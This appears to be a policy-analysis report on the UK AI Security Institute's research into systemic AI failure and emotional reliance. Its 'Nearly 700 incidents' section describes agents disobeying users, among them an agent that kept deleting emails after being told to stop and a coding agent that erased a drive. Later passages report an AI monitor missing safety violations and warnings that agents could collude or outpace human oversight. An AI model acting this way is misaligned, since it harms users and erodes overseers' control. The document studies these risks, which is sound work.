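If an AI agent stops working, the firm that depends on it has a problem, which becomes a public one if the failure spreads to other firms or affects many at once. AISI and the Bank of England have described ways this could happen, and AISI has paid outside researchers to study some of them. The reasoning behind these warnings is sound, but most of the evidence so far comes from models, simulations and surveys of adoption. AISI also funded a count of nearly 700 incidents from real use, most of which did little lasting harm.

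### Operators accept wrong answers

Staff in an electricity control room must match supply to demand minute by minute. Suppose an AI system forecasts demand and recommends which power stations to run. One freezing evening its forecast is far too low, but after months of accurate forecasts, the engineer on duty accepts it. Too few stations are running when people get home, and the engineer has to cut power to some districts to protect the rest.

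This example is hypothetical, but AISI names operators who rely on incorrect outputs as one of the weaknesses AI could bring to critical infrastructure. A more accurate system could even make the grid less safe if engineers check its recommendations less carefully. Suppose the system makes 1,000 recommendations a month, five of them wrong, and the engineers catch four, so one bad recommendation gets through. A better version makes only two mistakes a month, but the engineers find errors so rarely that they start to skim and catch only a quarter of them. On average, 1.5 bad recommendations now get through. These figures are invented, and researchers would have to watch real engineers to find out how quickly their checking declines.

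The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey of financial firms in October 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 80% of the firms that answered the full survey used agents to support decisions that remained under human control. The article also reports that 46% had agents that could act within set limits, 22% had agents with "conditional autonomy", and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures show who formally makes the decision, but not whether that person checks the agent's recommendations. A loan officer who approves 200 recommendations in a morning is formally in control, but may not have checked any of them.

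Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden doubts that human approval can be the main safeguard for AI agents. In a June 2026 speech quoted in FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*, she said relying on a person to oversee everything an agent does was unlikely to be realistic.

### Staff forget how to do the job

Engineers at a phone company reroute traffic when a cable breaks. If an AI system does this for five years, some of the engineers retire and the others get out of practice. Even if the system never made a mistake, the company would be in trouble on the day it stopped working. If the system took an hour to fix, and a cable broke during that hour when nobody knew how to reroute traffic, customers could be without service for much longer than an hour.

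The damage from an AI outage depends on how much of the work staff can still do by hand. The outage delays one repair in ten if staff can deal with the other nine themselves, but eight in ten if they can deal with only two. AISI's surveys and tool counts do not measure this, but a company could do so by turning the system off in a training room and giving staff last month's faults to solve.

Lost skill is also easy for regulators to miss. Breeden lists four areas that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, has monitored since April 2025: AI in the core decisions of banks and insurers, AI in financial markets, the failure of AI suppliers, and cyber attacks. The list has no separate item for whether staff could cope without AI, although that largely determines how bad a supplier's failure would be.

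The range of skills at risk is probably growing. Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change* that the length of software task the latest models could complete doubled about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024. In two years' time, employees may no longer practise work that they still do by hand this year.

### Many firms share one supplier

Suppose ten payment firms each use a different AI model to screen transactions, and each model fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01 to the tenth power, or 1 in 100 billion billion. If all ten firms instead rely wholly on one model with the same failure rate, they all fail together three to four times a year.

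| Arrangement | Average number of firms failing per day | Chance that at least one fails | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate models | 0.1 | 9.6% | 1 in 100 billion billion |
| One shared model | 0.1 | 1% | 1 in 100 |
| One shared model, plus a separate fallback at each firm that works nine times in ten | 0.01 | 0.65% | 1 in a trillion |

The average number of failures is the same whether firms use ten models or one, so no single firm has a reason to avoid the popular supplier. This harms customers, because a shop can switch to another payment firm when one is down, but not when they all are. The fallbacks in the last row make a huge difference, but only if they are really separate. They might all run on the same cloud company's computers, or rely on employees who have forgotten how to do the job.

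Real firms fall somewhere between complete independence and complete dependence on one supplier. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey of financial firms, outside suppliers provided a third of all AI uses, up from 17% in 2022. The top three suppliers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms reported, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. These figures predate the widespread use of agents in finance, and they don't measure how many firms could carry on without their supplier. In its *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026), the Bank warns that shared technologies and providers are making the financial system more interconnected.

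Shared suppliers sometimes fail, as when the ChatGPT outage of June 2025 affected otherwise unrelated businesses. The outage was an inconvenience rather than a crisis, presumably because few of them used ChatGPT for anything that could not wait a day.

UK regulators have rules for overseeing suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, but the rules apply only to companies that the Treasury designates as "critical third parties". The Commons Treasury Committee wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. Breeden reported that, as of April, the Treasury had not designated any company, though officials were gathering evidence.

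### Agents react to one another

In a liquidity crisis, people who need cash cannot sell what they own except at a very low price, even if it is perfectly sound. AI agents could contribute to one like this:

1. Bad news pushes the price of government bonds down by 2%.
2. Agents at several investment funds have instructions to limit losses, so they sell some of their bonds.
3. Other agents, which normally make money by buying from anyone who wants to sell, detect unusual selling and stop offering prices.
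4. With fewer buyers, the price falls further. Lenders demand more security from funds that borrowed to buy bonds, and those funds have to sell too.

A simple model shows why it matters how similarly the agents behave. Suppose every fall of 1% triggers sales that push the price down by a further k%. An initial fall of s then grows to:

s + sk + sk² + … = s / (1 − k)

This holds if k is between 0 and 1. The 2% fall becomes 2.5% if k is 0.2 and 10% if k is 0.8. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and the fall stops only when something outside the model stops it, such as a central bank buying bonds. k stays low if half the traders treat a falling price as a bargain and buy, but it could be much higher if most of them use similar AI models with similar instructions. People also panic together, so k was never zero, but AI agents can react within seconds.

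None of the agents in this example malfunctions. Business Quarter reports that the Financial Policy Committee made the same point in November 2026 and was also concerned about bank deposits. If a million customers have agents that look for the safest account, a rumour about one bank could lead those agents to empty it before its managers have arranged a loan.

The warnings have become more pointed over the past year. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of the committee, told MPs that the Bank saw no current systemic risk from AI in financial markets, as the journalist Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Hall mentioned herding, in which traders all move the same way, as a possible future risk. In June 2026 Breeden warned that agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they all responded alike, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England's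 Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (2026). By November Hall was also warning that trading agents could collude and threaten the supply of liquidity, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

The committee still considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited. The survey's finding that 22% of firms had agents with some autonomy is compatible with this view, because those firms might use them for tasks such as sorting invoices. The officials are warning about what agents could do and have not reported a market crisis that agents caused.

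The Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, on Project Logos, which puts AI agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. Breeden wrote in April that such work should reveal the conditions in which agents herd, and could help test remedies such as changing the agents' objectives. A simulation cannot show how likely those conditions are, because the researchers choose the agents, their instructions and the other traders.

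MPs think the authorities have been too slow. Maddock-Jones's *FCA, Treasury and BoE failing to manage AI risks to financial markets* reports the Treasury Committee's finding that they were exposing the public and the financial system to "potentially serious harm". The committee recommended AI-specific stress tests, in which regulators describe an imaginary shock and check whether firms would survive it. Breeden rejected the charge that the Bank was waiting to see what happened, citing its surveys, scenario analysis and work with AISI on financial agents. In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that the Bank was considering such a test. Both sides have a point, since the Bank had been studying the problem for years but, six months after the letter, was still deciding whether to run the tests MPs had asked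 for.

### The systemic safety grants

AISI's largest contribution to this subject may be funding other researchers. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* announced the opening of an £8.5 million fund for "systemic AI safety" in October 2024. The term covers the systems and infrastructure in which people use AI, not just the models. The first phase offered £4 million for about 20 projects, with up to £200,000 each, and the government promised the rest for later phases. The UK AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* described the first awards as exploratory, with a chance to bid for more substantial projects afterwards.

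Universities, businesses and non-profit organisations submitted more than 300 applications. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, over 150 external reviewers cut these to a shortlist of 82, an expert panel assessed the shortlist, and AISI chose 20. Fewer than 7% of the applications succeeded. Several of the winning projects concern critical sectors:

- **Telecoms.** A team at the University of Leeds is studying how AI agents make strategic decisions and cooperate in telecom networks. This bears on whether agents that each do their job well could still disrupt a network together.
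- **Dangerous workplaces.** The research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, is working with a company called Emlyn Square on safe AI for "high hazard environments".
- **Hospitals.** A company called Newton's Tree leads a project on how to introduce language models into clinical work and oversee them.
- **Finance.** A University of Edinburgh team is working on an AI-enabled guide to investment strategies. The title suggests a tool for investors more than a study of crashes. If it became popular, the researchers might have to consider what happens when everyone follows the same guide.

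AISI announced the projects' titles and teams but not their methods, so the awards show what it wanted to learn and are not evidence about the risks. It expected the projects to produce insights within 12 months. No title mentions energy, although the government named energy services as an example of a critical sector when it opened the fund. The Health and Safety Executive's project could still be relevant to power stations.

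Other grants fund research on how failures happen more generally. King's College London and two robotics companies are studying the skills people need to work safely with AI-controlled machinery, and teams in Edinburgh and London are testing how agents compete and cooperate. Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham is developing ways to investigate AI incidents that affect whole systems. His work could be especially useful because investigators who look only for a broken component may miss failures that happen when every component is working.

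A second programme, the Challenge Fund, is tied more closely to AISI's own priorities. In July 2025 AISI invited researchers, technologists and organisations to apply for money to work on the Societal Resilience team's four priorities, but did not give a budget. The fund could in principle pay for either a trial of AI companions or a study of power grids, so the fund's existence does not show how much AISI spends on systemic failure.

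### Nearly 700 incidents

AISI also funded a study of AI systems that misbehaved in real use, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, carried out the study. The study is not on the list of 20 systemic safety awards, so the money presumably came from elsewhere in AISI's budget.

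In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for signs of "scheming", which they define as covertly pursuing goals that a system's developers or users do not intend. They also counted related behaviour, such as open disobedience, so most of their cases need not involve a secret plan. They searched the social network X for posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, included a word suggesting scheming or shock, and had an image or a link to a shared conversation.

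The search produced about 3.4 million posts. A cheap language model discarded roughly 95% of them, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, rated the quality of evidence in the other 183,420 from 0 to 9. Of these, 895 scored five or more. Merging posts about the same event and removing experiments left 698 incidents.

In one incident, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. In another, a coding agent that was supposed to clear a cache erased a whole drive, including years of photographs. Most of the harm was minor or easy to reverse, and the researchers found no catastrophic cases.

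The total depends heavily on the minimum score they required. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly five, which allows for partial evidence or some doubt about credibility. A minimum of six would have left 182. They tested the scoring on 52 posts, where the model agreed with the consensus of two human experts (0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement) slightly better than the experts agreed with each other (0.70). However, they chose that model because it did best of nine on the same 52 posts, so its accuracy on new posts is probably a bit lower.

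### Does a fivefold rise mean that AI is getting worse?

The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, or 4.9 times as many. The rise is far too large to be chance, but a count of public reports is the product of several things:

reports = amount of use × incidents per use × share of incidents that people post

Suppose people used agents three times as much in March as in October, and a user whose agent misbehaved was 1.6 times as likely to post about it. There would be 4.8 times as many reports, even if the agents behaved as before.

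Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to allow for publicity by comparing the incidents with two other counts. Posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. Growing interest in the subject or irritation with AI is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase. But neither comparison accounts for growing use of agents. A person who lets an agent edit files has many more chances to lose them than a person who only asks a chatbot questions. Downloads of agents' tools had grown more than a hundredfold in about a year, so a threefold rise in use over five months is quite possible.

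Publicity can change the quality of reports as well as their number. After a story about a disobedient agent spreads, other users know what to look for and may take a screenshot where they would once have just complained. The screenshot raises the post's score, so an incident that would have scored four in October scores five in March. The researchers accept that more use of agents and better reporting could both have contributed. Publicity may eventually reduce reporting, if deleted files become so familiar that users stop posting about them.

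Researchers would need usage records, which mostly belong to AI companies, to find out whether agents misbehave more often per hour of use. The study is better suited to spotting new kinds of failure. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare it to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. A regulator can learn about a problem from such reports without learning how common it is.

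The incidents are only indirect evidence about systemic failure, because each typically affected one person or one firm. They do show that some agents get round restrictions in ordinary use, which would matter much more in a control room than in someone's inbox. The most important cases may also be missing, since a bank would be unlikely to post a screenshot of its agent making a serious mistake.

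### Weaker evidence than the emotional studies

AISI's work on emotional reliance has much more evidence behind it than the research on systemic failure. Its researchers randomly assigned thousands of people to different AI systems and conversations and measured the effects. Research on systemic failure has no equivalent trials. Its best evidence concerns the conditions for a failure, such as how many firms use agents or share a supplier, and the claim that these conditions could lead to a crisis still depends on argument. The emotional reliance trials established that a chatbot's manner affects attachment, but not that the attachment does much harm, whereas the harm from a systemic failure such as a long power cut is clear.

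Part of the difference is unavoidable, because nobody can randomly assign half the country's power grids to an AI system. Failures of this kind should also be rare, so a short period without one is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If crises occur at random, a year without one is compatible, at the 95% level, with an average rate of up to three a year. Lowering that limit to one a decade would take about 30 years without a crisis, and the technology would be very different by then.

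Researchers can get better evidence by testing each step separately. They could randomly assign control-room engineers to work either with an AI system that makes a few deliberate errors or without AI, and count the bad decisions. The same engineers could repeat the exercise after six months to see whether their skills had declined. Regulators could ask firms to run for a day without their main AI supplier. Engineers in the nuclear and aviation industries combine results like these in fault trees, which work backwards from a disaster to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. AISI already uses fault trees to study how people might lose control of AI systems, so it has the expertise to apply them to a blackout or a liquidity crisis.

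## How the findings were received and used

The survey finding that a third of UK adults had used AI for emotional support made headlines in Britain and abroad. AISI's trials got less attention, although they are better evidence of how chatbots affect people. Ministers have publicly acted on the institute's warnings about hacking and loss of control, but it is hard to find a decision that its research on emotional reliance changed.

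### From "have used" to "therapy"

AISI published its Frontier AI Trends Report on 18 December 2025. Most of the report is about hacking, science and safeguards, but the Guardian and the BBC both ran headlines about its survey on the use of AI for emotional support. The Guardian's headline was "Third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support, research reveals". The BBC's *One in three using AI for emotional support and conversation, UK says* (Vallance, 2025) reported that one in three adults "are using" AI in this way. The Guardian's wording is closer to the survey, which counted anyone who had done so even once in the past year.

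Other outlets changed the findings more. eWEEK's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* (2025) claimed that the findings exposed a "hidden mental health crisis". GMX's *A third of Brits use AI for emotional support* gave the right figure in its headline but reported that a majority of people turned to AI for social and emotional interactions. In Azerbaijan, Aliyeva's *One in three in UK uses AI for emotional support* (2025) rounded weekly use up to about 10%.

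| Outlet | What it reported | What the survey found |
|---|---|---|
| Vallance | One in three adults "are using" AI for emotional support or social interaction | 33% had done so at least once in the past year |
| eWEEK | 33% use AI for therapy | The question did not mention therapy |
| eWEEK and Aliyeva | 4% "rely" on AI daily | 4% used it daily |
| Aliyeva | About 10% use it weekly | 8% |
| GMX | A majority use it for social and emotional interactions | 33% |

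The change from "use" to "rely" is small but important. A man who chats with Alexa every morning while making tea might count as a daily user in the survey, but he would hardly notice if it broke.

GMX probably based its "majority" on a misreading of the 68% figure, which is the share of emotional users who had used general-purpose assistants. GMX also reported that 5% used bots designed as friends or romantic partners, but didn't explain that this was also a share of emotional users rather than the whole sample.

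The AI Security Institute was partly responsible for the looser wording because it had presented the survey under the heading "Emotional dependence". A journalist working quickly from that heading could easily have written "rely".

El.kz's *One in three using AI for emotional support and conversation, UK says* (2025), published in Kazakhstan the next day, repeats the BBC's text almost word for word. All of these articles rely on data from the same 2,028 people, who had signed up for a trial of talking to an AI, so the number of articles doesn't show how well supported the figure is.

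### The findings that got less attention

Vallance also covered AISI's analysis of a Reddit forum during chatbot outages, and called the withdrawal symptoms "self-described". The article has one sentence on the tools that let AI agents perform high-stakes tasks in finance. It doesn't mention either of the trials, although Kirk and colleagues had posted their paper on 1 December about the four-week trial.

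Because of this omission, a reader could reasonably infer that a third of the country is at risk of withdrawal. The article goes straight from the figure of one in three to people who felt anxious and slept badly when their chatbots failed. The survey covered adults who had mostly used ordinary assistants, while the distressed posts came from a forum for companion users, and AISI gave no figure for how many people were distressed.

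The four-week trial found more attachment but no measurable change in health. This result would have given a parent a better idea of the risk than "one in three", but it is harder to fit into a headline.

### Jobs and the environment

In the BBC article, Vallance also noted that the researchers had not considered whether AI would soon put people out of work, or the environmental impact of the computers that run it. AISI left these out because it studies only societal impacts closely linked to what AI can do. But Vallance wrote that some people consider both serious and imminent threats, and cited a peer-reviewed study, published hours earlier, suggesting that AI's environmental impact could be larger than previously thought.

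AISI's reason is more convincing for the environment than for jobs. The electricity a model uses depends on its size and how many people use it, and a less capable model can use as much as a more capable one. But an employer can replace a bookkeeper with AI only if the AI can keep books, so job losses are closely linked to capability. In May 2025, AISI itself had listed economic damage from labour market changes among the risks it meant to model.

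A stronger argument for leaving jobs out is that economists elsewhere in government and in universities already study employment and have better data on it than AISI does. AISI also hasn't ignored the subject altogether. A week before the report came out, Google DeepMind announced a research partnership with the institute that includes work on how AI could affect the labour market.

### Charities and clinicians had their own figures

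Similar figures had appeared before AISI reported that one in three people in the UK turned to chatbots for support. On 10 December, eight days before AISI's report, Welstead (2025) wrote in *AI therapy works best when you feel emotionally close to your chatbot* that more than one in three UK residents used AI to support their mental health. Welstead's figure probably came from a poll that the charity Mental Health UK had published in November.

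That poll found higher use than AISI did, though for what seems a narrower purpose. According to Healthcare Management's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, 37% of adults had used a chatbot for their mental health or wellbeing, including 64% of those aged 25 to 34 and 15% of those aged 55 and over. Men were more likely than women to have done so (42% to 33%), but in the Oxford survey they were less likely than women to seek personal and emotional support from chatbots. The wording of the questions may explain the difference, or different kinds of men may have answered the two surveys.

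A therapist who says "one in three" at a conference in 2026 could therefore be quoting either AISI or the charity. Doctors were also worried before AISI's report came out. The Independent's *Experts issue warning over people forming ‘emotional bonds’ with AI chatbots* (12 December 2025) describes a warning in the British Medical Journal.

Some clinical research also complicates AISI's concern about attachment. Welstead describes a University of Sussex analysis of feedback from 4,000 users of a mental health app, which found that therapy was more successful when users felt emotionally close to the chatbot. If closeness helps the therapy work, a company that made its app colder to prevent attachment might also make it less useful. But this kind of feedback can't show whether closeness improved the therapy or users grew close to the chatbot because it had helped them. The Sussex researchers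 also raise concerns about what they call "synthetic intimacy".

Therapists interviewed in *Young people turning to AI as loneliness takes toll on mental health*, from the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP), were more cautious. One thought chatbots could help with loneliness but tended to be a short-term fix, and could sometimes reinforce the loneliness. Another, Jeanine Connor, was more comfortable with people using AI to understand their mental health than using it for emotional support. These views fit the trials reasonably well, but the therapists could easily have formed them by listening to their clients.

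### Citations and decisions

A citation shows that somebody found a study relevant, but not that the study changed a decision. A minister, for example, may cite a survey to support a policy that officials had already drafted. One would need to know that the decision-makers had read the study, and have some reason to think they would otherwise have decided differently, to show that it influenced them.

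The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, a research review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, discusses AI companions and loneliness. It is an important summary for governments, but AISI provides its secretariat, so any coverage of AISI's studies is not fully independent.

UK policy on chatbots has changed for reasons other than this research. In February 2026 the government announced that it would make all AI chatbots comply with the illegal content duties in the Online Safety Act, the law that governs social media and other online services. The announcement followed a scandal over Grok, a chatbot that people had used to produce sexualised images of real people. These duties would do little about emotional reliance, because it isn't illegal for a chatbot to tell a lonely user every night that it has missed him. Ofcom, which enforces the act, also has its own research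 on how people use chatbots.

AISI's societal work has had a clearer influence on other research. AISI supported the Oxford survey, which asked much more detailed questions than AISI's own survey had. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* reports, for example, that a quarter of regular users look to chatbots for meaningful conversation. This influence is useful for a research institute, although AISI was partly responsible for the most detailed follow-up to its own survey.

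Among public authorities, the Bank of England has made the best-documented use of AISI's societal research. In April 2026, Sarah Breeden cited the Bank's joint work with AISI on financial agents as evidence to MPs that the Bank was already acting. This does not show that the tool counts changed any rule.

Parliament's main concerns in the autumn of 2026 were access to models and catastrophic risk. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked the prime minister about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The exchange came after an Anthropic researcher estimated a more than 10% chance that AI could threaten humanity's survival within ten years.

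MPs also had trouble arranging a meeting with AISI. The Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to Henry de Zoete on 7 September to ask for an urgent meeting, complaining that its July request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The delay may just reflect a busy summer in which the institute lost its parent department. But AISI's research is less likely to influence MPs if they can't question the researchers.

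### Research with AI companies

AISI's partnerships with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, include societal research. The agreement with Google DeepMind covers what the company calls "socioaffective misalignment", in which a model follows its instructions but behaves in ways that harm the user's wellbeing. An example would be an AI companion that keeps a tired student talking until three in the morning because the student asked it to.

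Companies could give AISI data that it cannot get anywhere else, such as how often each user comes back to a chatbot and at what time of night. Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. A company can also run much larger experiments. In the four-week trial, the share of people who wanted the AI more while liking it less was about 4.3 percentage points higher with the warm AI, with a rough interval from 0.2 to 8.5. If a company randomly assigned 100,000 users to each version and found the same difference, the interval would run from about 3.9 to 4.7.

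Voice is another promising subject. ElevenLabs could, in principle, produce the same script in a warm voice and a flat one, and researchers could test how much of people's attachment to a companion comes from its voice rather than its words.

AISI also depends on these companies for other things, which creates a risk. Suppose it found that a popular assistant made lonely users lonelier. The company that makes the assistant might also let AISI test new models for dangerous abilities, and it could stop doing so at any time. The institute's managers could take this into account before publishing, even if nobody threatened them. A company can also influence the results more quietly, by sharing data on adults but not on teenagers, or by agreeing to test a reminder to take a break but not a less flattering model.

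AISI could reduce these risks by publishing the terms of each partnership, registering its analysis plans in advance and keeping the right to publish without the company's approval. It could also list the data it requested but did not receive. Independent funding also helps, since researchers who do not need a company's money find it easier to publish unwelcome results.

### Seventeen days without early access

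AISI lost its privileged access for 17 days in the autumn of 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take that access for granted, even though the companies restored it.

Most of the societal studies would have been unaffected. For the four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, which anyone can download, and neither Meta nor the White House can take back a copy already on a researcher's computer. The survey needed only volunteers, and the studies of Reddit posts and agents' tools used public websites. The advice trial was a little more exposed because it depended on OpenAI continuing to offer GPT-4o, which was publicly available but ran on the company's computers.

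Early access would not have helped much with the trials, because the main one took four weeks and a company is unlikely to delay a release that long to wait for the results. But early access would be valuable for automated tests of a new model's warmth or sycophancy, which AISI could run in a few hours. It could then report a problem before millions of people had started talking to the model.

Researchers who use only open models, which nobody can withdraw, may end up measuring how people react to products that few still use. They can partly avoid this by testing commercial models after release, which requires no special access, but they could not steer those models without the company's help.

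Losing access to companies' models could also harm the societal work indirectly. If AISI loses access again, its directors may move staff and money into negotiating with companies or finding other ways to test their models. That would leave fewer resources for studies that don't need the access, such as one on loneliness.

### AI incidents and whole-society resilience

The measures on AI incidents that the government announced on 12 October 2026 overlap with AISI's research on systemic failure. According to the Cabinet Office, AI minister Kanishka Narayan argued for a "whole-society approach to resilience". The government would consider how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, and AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre would look at how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

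Near-miss reports could supply some of the evidence that research on systemic failure lacks. If an engineer in a control room corrects an AI forecast that is far too low, the power stays on and nobody outside the building hears about the error. A large collection of such reports would show which errors recur and how often people catch them, though it would still omit errors that nobody noticed.

The government had yet to work out the details of the measures with Parliament and the operators of essential services. Their legal basis was also fairly narrow, because the government planned to consider them through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules, which concern services such as hospitals and utilities. A hospital might have to report a failure of its AI system, but a person's withdrawal from friends because of a chatbot would be unlikely to count as an incident. So "whole-society"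 in October described who should help to prepare more than the range of harms they should prepare for.

The announcement is consistent with AISI's work on agents and with its funded projects, such as Carl Macrae's research on investigating incidents. But the government had also just seen a series of real AI incidents, which are at least as likely to have prompted the announcement.

### The letter to the prime minister

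The letter that de Zoete and Burnikell sent to Andy Burnham on 29 November had a much more obvious effect. Burnham quoted its conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The directors stressed that they were highly uncertain, but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

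Their evidence was about capabilities and control. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, and that by February it was doubling in under five. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the letter, covering the automation of AI research and the lack of reliable methods for controlling models. Neither Faisal nor The Straits Times mentions anything in the letter about emotional reliance.

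The letter is relevant to overreliance, though de Zoete and Burnikell treat the subject as one of control. They warned that AI systems could take over more of AI development while people became less able to monitor them. Faisal reports that, by Anthropic's own figures, AI led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The people who build and check AI may therefore lose their skills, like the phone company engineers who forget how to reroute traffic.

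Using AI to check other AI may not solve the problem. According to Faisal, when AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's newest models, review transcripts for safety violations, the model missed known violations in 19% of them. The figure rose to 51% when the model could also read the reasoning written by the AI it was reviewing. A company that relied on such a reviewer without checking its work would be overreliant in the sense AISI has studied elsewhere.

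*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, describes Burnham's announcement of a new cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and a plan to seek international agreement on four "guardrails": human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI does good rather than harm. The announcement does not mention emotional reliance. The fourth guardrail could in theory cover chatbots that leave people lonelier, but it is explained in terms of science, medicine and keeping AI away from "bad actors".

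The evidence of influence is stronger for the letter than for any of the societal studies. Burnham had read it, quoted it and asked AISI to publish it, and he announced related measures the same day. But the letter wasn't the only cause of those measures. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, and a cyberattack, probably carried out with the help of AI, had just forced Department for Work and Pensions services offline.

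The government highlighted another £500 million in the Budget for testing advanced AI, improving cyber defences with AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It gave no separate figure for research on how people use AI. The money could still help AISI's societal work, particularly on public services that must keep running when a system fails.

### What AISI should concentrate on

In October, Taylor asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew louder. Burnham has since given it the additional task of publishing details of new international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December, and has offered its expertise to other countries.

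Cavanaugh and Camilleri worry about overstretching AISI's technical staff. They want AISI to concentrate on what it can do better than anyone else and avoid, for example, becoming a research funder. They propose instead that it help British AI-testing companies become trusted suppliers, partly by developing Inspect, its free software for testing models. They also want it to lead research on subjects such as verifying how developers have built and tested their systems.

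AISI already funds research. Running a competition takes time from people who could be testing models, which supports Cavanaugh and Camilleri's case. But outside reviewers did much of the work of choosing the systemic safety projects, and a grant can pay for skills that AISI lacks. Its staff are unlikely to know more about hospital wards than the people who work on them. Another public body could run the grants, but AISI would have to stay closely involved if it wanted the projects to answer its questions.

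The same argument could weaken the case for the emotional studies, because universities can also run surveys and trials. Researchers in France ran a larger trial than either of AISI's, with a comparison group that carried on as normal. AISI's advantage is clearest when a study combines a large trial with technical work on the model itself, as the four-week trial did. It is weakest for a simple survey, which a polling company could run for less.

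Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose, among other things, that AISI work, possibly with ARIA (the government's agency for high-risk research), to develop a research programme on ways to identify agents and trace what they do. This would directly help the research on agents and could give banks a way to tell an agent's payments from a person's.
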